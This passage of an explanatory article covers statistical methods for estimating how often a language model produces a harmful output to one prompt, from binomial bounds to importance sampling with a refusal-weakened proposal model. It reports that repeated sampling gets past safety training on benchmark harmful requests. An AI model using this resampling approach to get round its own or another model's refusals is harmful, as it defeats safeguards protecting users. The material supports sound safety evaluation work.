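# Estimating how often a language model gives a harmful output to a given prompt

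## What the failure probability of a single prompt is

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt, which is the whole fixed input including any system instructions, and writes an output piece by piece, using a random draw to choose each piece. The same prompt can therefore produce different outputs. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or violence. This training makes harmful outputs rare but not impossible, so a prompt that the model has refused a thousand times may still produce a harmful output on a later attempt.

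Much safety testing consists of red teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. A successful search proves that a failure can happen. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not establish how often the failure happens. Measuring that requires rare-event estimation, a set of statistical methods already used in finance and manufacturing, which researchers have been adapting to language models since about 2024. In the simplest case, the goal is to estimate the probability that a given model's next output to a given prompt is harmful.

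### From token probabilities to whole outputs

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that are all positive and add up to one. A random draw picks a token, the program appends it to the text so far, and the network computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text. The probability of a complete output y = (y₁, …, y_T) for a prompt x is the product of the probabilities at the separate steps:

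$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents the possible outputs to a prompt as a tree. Each branch is a token with its probability, each leaf is a complete output, and the probability of a leaf is the product of the probabilities of the branches that lead to it.

Suppose a refusal to some prompt nearly always opens with the same word, and a compliant opening has probability 0.001. If the next token then has probability 0.1 and the remaining tokens together have probability 0.01, that one output has probability 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a million. But many other outputs share the compliant opening. If that opening leads to a harmful output half the time, the chance of a harmful output is 0.0005, five hundred times the chance of the single output. The failure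 probability is the sum of the probabilities of a great many harmful outputs, each of them very unlikely.

There are too many possible outputs to add up all their probabilities. GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Yang and colleagues count about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences.

The operator of a model also chooses decoding settings, which alter the probabilities before the draw. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes the common ones. Temperature, written T, divides every logit by T before the softmax, which amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

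$$P_T(v)\;\propto\;P(v)^{1/T}$$

At T = 1 the token probabilities stay the same. If a step has only two candidates, a refusing token with probability 0.999 and a compliant one with probability 0.001, the compliant token's probability falls to about one in a million at T = 0.5 and rises to about 3% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, and the result is greedy decoding, which always picks the top token without random sampling.

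Two other settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 to 0.95. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the two-token example, top-p at 0.95 would keep only the refusing token, so the whole compliant branch of the tree would have probability zero. Without either setting, every token has a positive probability at every step, and so does every harmful text that fits in the length limit.

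The greedy output is also a poor guide to what random draws produce. In Aboulalaâ's example, the most likely word has probability 0.45 at each step, so the path that takes it seven times in a row has probability 0.45⁷, about 0.004 (the paper gives 0.0023, which is the value for 0.42). That path is still the most likely among those that branch in this way, but more than 99 in 100 random draws produce a different one.

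### The definition of r(x)

To call an output harmful one needs a judge: a word list, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. Write J(x, y) = 1 if the judge flags output y as a harmful response to prompt x, and 0 if not. The per-prompt failure probability is

$$r(x)=\Pr_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\big[J(x,y)=1\big]=\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\,J(x,y)$$

r(x) is the chance that one output drawn for prompt x gets flagged. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., ICML 2026) uses the same definition under the name query-risk.

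The failure probability r(x) depends on the model weights, decoding settings, system prompt and judge as well as the prompt x, although the notation shows only x. Changing any of those four defines a new r(x).

Nazeri and colleagues computed guaranteed lower bounds on r(x) at several temperatures. For one harmful request to Llama 3.2 3B, with top-k at 10, the bound was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at temperature 0.2 and about 4 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 1.0. For another request to the same model, the order was partly reversed, with a bound of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ at temperature 0.4 and 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ at 1.0. The bounds come from a search of a thousand tokens, so some of the variation may come from the search and not from r(x). But r(x) itself could in principle be higher at a lower temperature, because lowering the temperature favours the continuation that is already most likely, and past a certain point in the text that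 may be the harmful one.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answer 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, using five random seeds at each temperature. A language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label differed between seeds for an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Yet the rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests this may be because sampling at higher temperatures produces less coherent text. Five samples per setting are too few to detect a failure that occurs once in ten thousand, so the study is informative only for prompts where r(x) is fairly large.

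The 7.8% at temperature 0 arises partly because greedy decoding often gives different text from run to run, though in theory it should not. Larsen found that the raw text of the five greedy responses was identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, and for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The differences in text probably come from rounding differences when a graphics processor handles many requests at once. Some of the flips came from the judge, which gave different labels to identical text.

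The measured failure rate also depends on the judge. Larsen had two models label the same 35,005 responses. One labeled 1,955 (5.6%) as full compliance and the other labeled 2,915 (8.3%), and both counts contain mistakes.

### Two sources of chance

Whether a failure occurs in deployment depends on the prompt a user sends and the output the model samples for it. We can treat the prompt as a draw from a distribution D. The failure probability r(x) is for a fixed prompt x, so it reflects only the randomness in sampling the output. Averaging r(x) over D gives the failure rate when both the prompt and the output are random.

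Published work differs in whether it studies randomly drawn prompts or randomly drawn outputs to a fixed prompt, and "probability" in a title can refer to either. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, vary the prompt and make the model deterministic, so that it always returns its top token. This makes r(x) either 0 or 1 for every prompt, and only the choice of prompt is random. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines an explicit distribution over prompts and estimates how often they lead to severe behaviour. Yang et al. and Angell et al. instead fix the prompt and study the output.

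An average over prompts can hide a good deal. Take two models and a test set of two prompts:

| | r(x₁) | r(x₂) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.000000001 | 0.005 |

A benchmark that draws one output per prompt cannot distinguish the two models, because each will show a failure in about one run in a hundred. A user who sends x₂ a thousand times has a 99.3% chance of getting a harmful output from model A and about a one-in-a-million chance with model B. For a user who sends x₁ a hundred times, the chance is 39% with A and 63% with B. Unlike the developer of A, the developer of B also has an obvious place to start repairs.

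### One output against ten thousand

Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behaviour goes undetected when a model answers each prompt only once. They used the 313 harmful requests of StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get round the safety training). Five open, safety-trained models each answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. The benchmark's judge scores responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful output.

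| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 outputs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, that is one request out of 313 on the greedy test and 56 after repeated sampling. The safety ranking of models can also change. Angell and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample sizes but no longer did after about 1,000 outputs per request.

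The 74.0% is the share of requests for which 10,000 attempts produced at least one flagged output, not a failure rate, and it would keep rising with more attempts. A request with r(x) = 10⁻⁴ has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 10,000 draws, and a request with r(x) = 10⁻⁶ has a 1% chance. So most of the newly exposed requests could have very small r(x). The comparison also changes the decoding rule and the number of outputs at the same time. With this many attempts, the count depends heavily on the judge's accuracy, since a judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests even if the model refused every time.

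An older benchmark, *SORRY-Bench* (2024), seems to contradict this. It compared greedy decoding with temperature 0.7 and found no significant effect on how often models refuse. Both findings can hold because average refusal rates mainly reflect the prompts that fail often. If three quarters of the requests had r(x) = 10⁻⁴ and the rest had zero, the average refusal rate would drop by less than 0.01 percentage points.

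How much does a value like 10⁻⁹ matter? Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure from OpenAI of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If every message had a failure probability of one in a billion, then

2.5 × 10⁹ messages per day × 10⁻⁹ failures per message = 2.5 failures per day.

No one has measured such a uniform rate, and real messages will differ enormously in r(x), but the expected number of failures is the sum of r(x) over all messages sent. A single determined user can also send the same prompt many times. Among the 454 pairs of prompt and model in which at least one of 20 responses fully complied, Larsen reports a median of two attempts to the first success. These were the easier cases, since pairs with no success in 20 responses were excluded. For a prompt with r(x) = 10⁻⁴, the expected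 number of attempts to the first success is 10,000, which is tedious by hand but easy for a script.

### What makes an estimate good

An estimator uses a finite set of outputs to estimate r(x). The obvious one is plain Monte Carlo, which draws n outputs from the model itself and reports the fraction that the judge flags. If the true r(x) is 10⁻⁶ and n is 1,000, about 999 in 1,000 runs of this estimator will contain no failures and produce an estimate of zero. About one run in 1,000 will contain a single failure and produce an estimate of 0.001, which is 1,000 times too high.

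The average over all these runs is exactly 10⁻⁶, the true value, so the estimator is unbiased. A single run can still be far from the true value. The variance measures how far the runs scatter around their average. Here the typical scatter (the standard deviation) is about 0.00003, which is small in absolute terms but some thirty times larger than r(x). For rare events we therefore use the relative error, which is the error divided by the true value.

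Relative error has a defect of its own. An underestimate can never be off by more than 100%, however bad it is, while an overestimate can be off by any amount. If the truth is 10⁻⁶, a guess of 10⁻⁷ has a relative error of 90% and a guess of 10⁻⁵ one of 900%, though each misses by a factor of ten. Log error treats the two alike. It is the distance between guess and truth in orders of magnitude,

$$\left|\log_{10}\hat r(x)-\log_{10} r(x)\right|$$

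and equals 1 in both cases.

A guess of zero has infinite log error, which is a problem because plain Monte Carlo returns zero so often. Squared error is too lenient on a guess of zero. In the example above, a method that ignores the data and always answers zero has a mean squared error a thousand times smaller than plain Monte Carlo's, and dividing by the square of the true value doesn't change that ranking. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates, which can miss a real danger, than overestimates, which waste auditing effort. In their experiments, one of two estimators scored better when both kinds of error were penalized equally, but worse when underestimates were penalized much more.

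Yang and colleagues point out another problem with averaging the squared relative error. A few very large errors can dominate the average, and if they are rare enough, a test of a few hundred repeated runs may include none of them and make an unreliable method look accurate. They instead report the log error that 95% of repeated runs stay within. A single extreme run is less likely to distort this figure, but the figure leaves out the worst 5% of runs.

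## Counting failures in repeated samples

Plain Monte Carlo treats the model as a biased coin. Let K be the number of failures among n outputs for one prompt. If the draws are independent and the failure probability r(x), written r from here on, stays the same throughout, K follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}\,r^{k}(1-r)^{n-k}$$

The formula does not depend on the length or content of the outputs. If r is the same, K has the same distribution whether the model has two possible answers or 10⁴⁷. Statements about r can therefore be exact even though nobody can list all the possible outputs.

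### The price of precision

The estimate of r is K/n. A single judgement, scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, has variance r(1 − r), and averaging n independent judgements divides that variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, and dividing it by r gives the relative standard error:

$$\frac{1}{r}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{nr}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{nr}}$$

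The precision of the estimate depends on nr, the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 expected failures, which takes 10,000 outputs at r = 10⁻² and 100 million at r = 10⁻⁶. At 128 tokens per output, the second case means generating 12.8 billion tokens and judging 100 million outputs for a single prompt.

Ten expected failures are enough to estimate the order of magnitude, with a relative error of about 32%. At a failure probability of r = 10⁻⁶, that still takes ten million outputs.

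### What a clean run proves

Often the count is zero. The estimate is then zero too, but the run still rules out large values of r. The chance that n independent outputs are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ, which shrinks as r grows. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the 95% upper confidence bound:

$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and, for small r, the natural logarithm of 1 − r is nearly −r. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975, and drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

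If none of 10,000 sampled outputs is harmful, the 95% upper bound on r is 3 × 10⁻⁴. If r were higher than that, a sample with no harmful outputs would occur less than one time in twenty. The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a bound above the true r. The probability that this particular prompt has r below 3 × 10⁻⁴ is a different quantity, which also depends on what one believed before the test.

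Certifying that r is below 10⁻⁶ takes about 3 million clean outputs, roughly a thirtieth of the number needed to measure an r of 10⁻⁶ to within 10%. However, a prompt with a true r of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the limit, would still fail this test about 26% of the time by producing at least one failure in 3 million outputs. Certifying a limit of 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion clean outputs, more than the daily message count that Liu and colleagues cite for all of ChatGPT.

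Ten clean outputs give an exact upper bound of 26%, which is far too high as an estimate of the failure rate for a prompt the model nearly always refuses. The bound mostly reflects how little testing there was. The same problem is known in drug safety, where the 3/n rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. The rule is also inaccurate at ten outputs, giving 30%. The exact formula works at any confidence level, an advantage that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* stresses for small clinical studies. At 99% the bound is about 4.6/n.

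### When some outputs fail

The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for rare failures. After zero failures its width is zero, as if the rate were known exactly, and after one failure in 10,000 its lower end is negative. The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, avoids these problems by using the binomial distribution directly. If k failures are observed, its lower end is the failure rate r at which the chance of k or more failures is 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which the chance of k or fewer is 2.5%. The interval contains the true r in at least 95% of runs. It is often a little wider than necessary because the number of failures must be a whole number.

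These are the 95% intervals for 10,000 outputs:

| Failures | Estimate of r | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 10⁻² | 8.1 × 10⁻³ to 1.2 × 10⁻² |

The upper end of the interval is more than 200 times the lower end after one failure, and about four times the lower end after ten. A footnote in Angell and colleagues gives the ten-failure case but prints the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is smaller than the lower end, so the exponent is evidently a typo.

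The upper limit in the first row is higher than the 3 × 10⁻⁴ derived above because a two-sided interval splits its 5% of allowed error between the two ends. A tester who only wants an upper bound can put all 5% at the upper end.

### Bounds on unlearned and aligned models

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) applied such bounds to language model outputs before the recent work on rarer failures. The paper mainly studies unlearning, which is training a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Researchers usually checked unlearning with one greedy output per question. Scholten and colleagues instead drew 1,024 outputs per prompt, using top-p sampling with p = 0.9, and computed the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound at 99% confidence.

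One test used a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. The knowledge appeared to be gone under greedy decoding, yet the upper bound on the leak probability was above 10% for 38% of the questions. With 1,024 outputs, a bound above 10% requires roughly 80 leaks, so the high bounds came from the model giving the supposedly forgotten answer in about 8% or more of its outputs, not merely from a small sample.

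The alignment experiments used the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and three open models (Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B). A classifier scored the toxicity of 128-token outputs. For all three models, sampled outputs were on average much more toxic than greedy ones, and the bounds on the full set also showed that greedy decoding understated the risk.

Sampling 1,024 outputs gives little information about rare failures. If none of them leaks, the 99% upper bound on the leak rate is 0.45%, so prompts with r = 10⁻⁴ and r = 10⁻⁹ would usually give the same result. The bounds also hold only for top-p sampling at 0.9, which removes the unlikely response openings that would most often lead a well-trained model to fail.

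Scholten and colleagues also bounded graded scores, such as the fraction of a secret that an answer reveals. They used the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of scores can lie from the true one. It adds a fixed margin of √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), where α is the allowed error. For their sample size and α = 0.01, the margin is 4.7 percentage points, ten times the bound from a yes-or-no count with no failures. When failures are rare, choosing a threshold in advance and counting the answers that cross it gives a tighter bound.

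### What breaks the guarantee

All of these bounds assume that the tester fixed n before looking at the data. Suppose r is exactly 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a developer wants to show that it is lower. The developer draws 10,000 outputs and passes the prompt if none are harmful. Otherwise, the developer continues to about 15,800 outputs in total, where the 95% bound permits one failure, and then to about 21,000, where it permits two. Each check on its own has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the prompt, but the chance that at least one of the three does so is 9.4%, and further checks increase it.

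A p-value is the chance of data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) cite the result that a tester who watches a p-value continuously and stops when it looks significant is certain to eventually reject a true hypothesis. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes choosing the sample size by peeking at the data as a form of p-hacking.

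The simplest remedy is to write down the number of samples, n, beforehand and report the result whatever it is. A tester who wants the freedom to stop early or continue can use a confidence sequence. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines this as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee therefore holds whenever the tester stops, for any reason.

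Ding, Gandy and Hahn (2016), in *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests*, use a version for binomial counts that dates from 1970 and needs no tuning. After n outputs with k failures, the interval consists of every candidate value p for which

$$(n+1)\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}>\alpha$$

At α = 0.05 and ten failures in 10,000 outputs, this gives an interval from 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.2 × 10⁻³, noticeably wider than Clopper–Pearson. With no failures in 10,000, the upper end is 1.2 × 10⁻³, four times the rule-of-three value. Getting it below 10⁻⁶ takes about 20 million outputs without a failure, compared with 3 million under the rule of three.

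The choice of sequence matters a lot when r is small. Howard and colleagues report that a good confidence sequence can be less than twice as wide as the usual interval, but that comparison is for averages of ordinary data. They also give a simple closed formula whose width depends only on n and α, though they advise against using it in practice unless simplicity is vital. For yes-or-no outcomes, the formula gives an upper bound on r of about 2% after 10,000 outputs with no failures. Bringing the bound below 10⁻⁶ would take about five trillion such outputs, because the formula ignores the low variance of rare events. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound of this type. Its procedure samples one prompt repeatedly and stops once the interval lies wholly above or wholly below the permitted rate. This works when the permitted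 rate is a few per cent.

A tester with one particular limit in mind can do much better. Zhou and colleagues use a running likelihood ratio, an idea from Abraham Wald's sequential tests of 1945, to test whether a system's scores fall below a threshold. The method works equally well for showing that failures are rarer than some limit. For example, the limit r₀ might be 10⁻⁶ and a more optimistic value r₁ might be 10⁻⁷. The ratio starts at 1, and after every output the tester multiplies it by the probability of the observed result under r₁ divided by its probability under r₀. A clean output raises the ratio by about nine parts in ten million, and a failure divides it by ten. If the true r is at or above the limit, the ratio has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the tester stops, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty.

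So a tester who sees the product reach 20 can declare r below 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, however often they checked it. With no failures, this takes 3.3 million outputs, a tenth more than the fixed test, and each failure adds about 2.6 million. The developer must choose both values before sampling, and learns only whether r is below the chosen limit.

Choosing prompts after seeing the results biases the estimates for those prompts. If 100 prompts all have r = 10⁻⁴ and each is sampled 10,000 times, the expected count is one failure per prompt, but the worst of the hundred will usually show at least four. Four failures give an estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and a Clopper–Pearson interval that starts at 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, so the interval for the prompt that looks worst excludes the true value. Selecting the prompts with the fewest failures leads to underestimates instead. Using one batch of outputs to choose the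 prompts and a fresh batch to estimate r avoids this bias. A bound meant to hold for many prompts at once also needs a stricter confidence level.

Zhou and colleagues handle this choice differently, for audits in which practitioners pick 10 to 50 test cases as they go. They test the claim that no sizeable group of inputs scores below a threshold. Because the claim covers every such group, the auditor can pick the next group based on earlier results without inflating the error rate. Rejecting the claim shows that at least one sizeable group scores below the threshold, but it does not estimate r for any particular prompt.

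Dependence between outputs is harder to notice because it doesn't show in the count. If a server caches its answer and returns it 10,000 times, the tester has one sample. If a script uses each of 1,000 random seeds ten times and the outputs repeat, a run with no harmful outputs supports an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻³, not 3 × 10⁻⁴. Leaving earlier answers in the conversation changes the prompt, and an unannounced model update during a run changes r.

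Most of the remedies are routine: using a new session and seed for every output, turning off caching, recording the model version, and comparing the early and late parts of the run. Identical outputs alone don't prove a fault, since a model that assigns very high probability to one refusal will often repeat it word for word. When outputs come in groups that share some of their randomness, it is safer to count groups instead, treating a group as failed if any output in it failed. The resulting upper bound on the rate of failed groups is also an upper bound on r, because an output can only fail if its group does.

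### Why the other methods still depend on it

Plain Monte Carlo requires only sending the prompt and reading the outputs, so it works on a commercial model whose weights and token probabilities are secret. The method that Angell and colleagues propose requires the weights. Plain Monte Carlo also makes no assumption about which outputs are harmful or how the model produces them. A judge that mislabels outputs will distort the count, but it distorts every method that relies on the same judge.

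For these reasons researchers check faster methods against a long run of plain sampling. Angell and colleagues checked their own estimates against the counts from 10,000 outputs per request, 15.65 million in total. They left out requests with a count of zero because these gave no reference value. They also acknowledge that the counts are less reliable where r is very low. A request with a single failure in 10,000 could have an r anywhere between 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, so another method's estimate could be a tenth of the observed rate and still be right.

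## Importance sampling from a less safe version of the model

When failures are rare, nearly all the outputs sampled by plain Monte Carlo are refusals. In importance sampling, an old statistical method, the tester instead samples from a proposal model, Q, that fails much more often on the same prompt than the target model under study, P. The tester then scales each failure down according to how much less likely P was than Q to write it. Angell and colleagues make Q by weakening P's tendency to refuse.

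### The weighted estimate

For each output y drawn from the proposal, the tester computes an importance weight, the target's probability for that exact text divided by the proposal's:

$$w(y)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}$$

The estimate of r from N outputs is the average of the weights, with every harmless output counted as zero:

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(y_i)\,J(x,y_i)$$

Suppose the proposal generates some harmful text with probability 0.02 and the target generates it with probability 0.000002. Each appearance of the text then has a weight of 0.0001, so it counts as 0.0001 of a failure.

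The estimate is unbiased because Q cancels when we average over everything the proposal might write:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r]=\sum_y Q(y\mid x)\,\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\,J(x,y)=\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,J(x,y)=r(x)$$

This works only if Q(y|x) is above zero for every harmful output the target can produce. Angell and colleagues require the proposal to be able to produce every output the target can. Yang and colleagues require this only for harmful outputs, which is enough because all other outputs contribute zero to the estimate.

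Decoding settings can prevent the proposal from producing every harmful output the target can. If the tester samples the proposal with top-p and the target runs without it, some harmful outputs have zero probability under the proposal, and the estimate falls short of r on average by exactly their total probability under the target. The weights must use both models' probabilities after temperature and truncation.

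### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal is the target model conditioned on failure:

$$Q^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)\,J(x,y)}{r(x)}$$

The ideal proposal Q\* produces only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the target model. Every weight P/Q\* then equals r(x), the probability that the target gives a harmful output to prompt x, so a single output would give the exact answer.

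Testers can't use the ideal proposal Q\* directly, because its formula contains r, the probability they are trying to estimate. Sampling from Q\* without knowing r is no easier. Drawing from the target until it gives a harmful output takes 1/r draws on average. Building the output token by token requires knowing, for every prefix, the chance that the finished output will be harmful, and Yang and colleagues point out that before the first token this chance is r itself. Q\* is still a useful standard of comparison, since a real proposal's error depends on how it differs from Q\*.

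### Two ways for a proposal to be bad

A proposal can depart from the ideal by failing too rarely, or by producing the wrong mixture of failures. Let s be the proposal's own failure rate. Let P_F and Q_F be the two models' distributions over harmful outputs only, each rescaled to add up to 1. The chi-square distance between them is

$$c=\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}}\frac{\big(P_F(y)-Q_F(y)\big)^2}{Q_F(y)}$$

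It is zero when the proposal keeps the target's proportions and becomes very large when the proposal nearly ignores something that the target does fairly often. In these terms, the variance formula that Yang and colleagues give becomes

$$\frac{N\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)}{r^2}=\frac{1+c}{s}-1$$

The left side is the relative variance per sample. Dividing it by N and taking the square root gives the relative standard error.

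A harmful output y has probability r·P_F(y) under the target and s·Q_F(y) under the proposal, so its weight is (r/s)·P_F(y)/Q_F(y). The proposal produces a harmful output with probability s, and the average of (P_F/Q_F)² over those outputs is 1 + c, so the mean squared contribution of one sample is s·(r/s)²·(1 + c) = r²(1 + c)/s. Subtracting the squared mean, r², gives the variance, and dividing that by r² gives the right-hand side of the identity.

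In plain Monte Carlo, Q equals P, so s = r, c = 0, and the relative variance is 1/r − 1, as before. A proposal with s = 0.5 and c = 0 has a relative variance of 1, so 100 outputs give a relative error of 10% however small r is. At r = 10⁻⁶, plain sampling needs 100 million outputs for the same precision.

The tester can estimate s by counting failures in the sample. Checking c is harder, because its largest terms come from failures that the proposal rarely generates.

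### An unbiased estimate that is nearly always too low

Suppose a prompt can fail in two ways. The target gives a blunt harmful answer with probability 0.00001 and a hedged one, which opens with a disclaimer, with probability 0.00009. So r is 0.0001. Consider two proposals, one balanced and one lopsided, which both fail about half the time:

| Failure | Target probability | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
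|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |
| Hedged | 0.00009 | 0.45 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 90 |

The balanced proposal keeps the target's one-to-nine ratio, so c is zero and every failure has the same weight. About 250 of 500 outputs will be failures, which gives an estimate of about 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001. Its relative standard error is 1/√500, or about 4.5%. Plain Monte Carlo would need five million outputs to reach the same relative standard error.

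With the lopsided proposal, 500 outputs also contain about 250 failures, but almost certainly all of them are blunt. The estimate is then 250 × 0.00002 / 500 = 0.00001, ten times too low. A hedged answer turns up in about one run in 2,000, and its weight of 90 raises the estimate to about 90/500 = 0.18, which is 1,800 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, because the ordinary runs contribute 0.00001 to the average over all runs and the rare ones contribute 0.18 × 0.0005 = 0.00009, which add up to the correct 0.0001. But a tester who makes one run will almost certainly get the low value.

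For this proposal, (1 + c)/s is about 810,000, compared with 10,000 for plain Monte Carlo. The proposal therefore requires 81 times as many samples, even though half of its outputs are failures.

Nothing in the ordinary run reveals the problem. All the failures have equal weight, so their scatter suggests an error of 4.5%, the same as for the balanced proposal. The usual measure of how even the weights are is the effective sample size:

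$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is about 250 for both proposals, whether computed over the 250 failures or over all 500 outputs, where each refusal has a weight of about 2. Yang and colleagues call it under-coverage when a proposal gives some failures far too little probability relative to the target. They warn that failures missing from the sample can make c arbitrarily large while the effective sample size stays high.

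Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a general version of this for the variance computed from the sample. Suppose a tester stops as soon as that variance drops below some tolerance. Then there is a number of samples, depending only on the tolerance, by which the test will very probably have declared success, whatever the two distributions are. But the number of samples needed can be arbitrarily large, depending on the distributions, so the test must sometimes declare success too early. The number in their proof is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is mainly of theoretical interest. In practice, they suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs and accepting the sample when that average is below about 0.01. They also give a case where this check fails, in which the proposal rarely draws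 one outcome with a large weight. The lopsided proposal is such a case, since its largest weight is typically about 0.004 of the total.

Even with under-coverage, the estimate divided by 20 is a valid 95% lower bound on r, provided the tester fixed the proposal and N beforehand. This is because the estimate is never negative and averages r, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20r in at most one run in twenty. A developer would want an upper bound before release, but there is no matching one.

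### How many samples a proposal needs

The variance identity describes the average squared error, which can depend on one run in thousands. Chatterjee and Diaconis instead ask how many samples make a typical run accurate. Their answer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the ideal proposal and the actual one:

$$D=\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}}P_F(y)\,\ln\frac{P_F(y)}{Q(y\mid x)}$$

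The required number of samples is roughly e^D, provided the logarithm in this formula stays close to its average D for most of the target's failures. With many more samples than e^D, the estimate is usually close to r. With far fewer, it will probably be too low, because the theorem bounds the chance that the estimate reaches any fixed fraction of r, such as half. The change between these two cases is sharp when the number of samples is measured on a logarithmic scale.

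For plain Monte Carlo, e^D is 1/r. In general, e^D is 1/s times a penalty for sampling failures in the wrong proportions, so it combines the same two effects as the variance identity. It is 2 for the balanced proposal and about 195,000 for the lopsided one.

That second number is too optimistic because Chatterjee and Diaconis's condition fails here. The logarithm is −1.6 for blunt answers and 13.7 for hedged ones, so it doesn't stay near its average of 12.2. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces their result with an exact criterion. Over a sequence of ever harder problems, the estimate converges to the truth if and only if the sample size outgrows the ratio P_F(y)/Q(y|x) for nearly all of the target's failures. Nine in ten of the target's failures here are hedged, with a ratio of 900,000, so a tester needs several million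 outputs from the lopsided proposal before a typical run gives an accurate estimate. The paper also proves that the number of observed failures must grow for the estimate to converge, but that this growth doesn't guarantee convergence.

The variance can also overstate how many samples are needed. Beh and colleagues analyse the best bell-shaped proposal for estimating how often a bell-shaped variable exceeds a very high threshold. As the event gets rarer, e^D settles at about 1.5, so a modest sample is enough, yet the variance of the estimate is infinite. They conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster than this proposal once there are enough samples for both to work. Language model failures don't have such a simple distribution, and nobody knows how small e^D can be made for them.

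### Why long outputs make the weights unstable

The probability of an output is a product over its tokens, and so is its weight:

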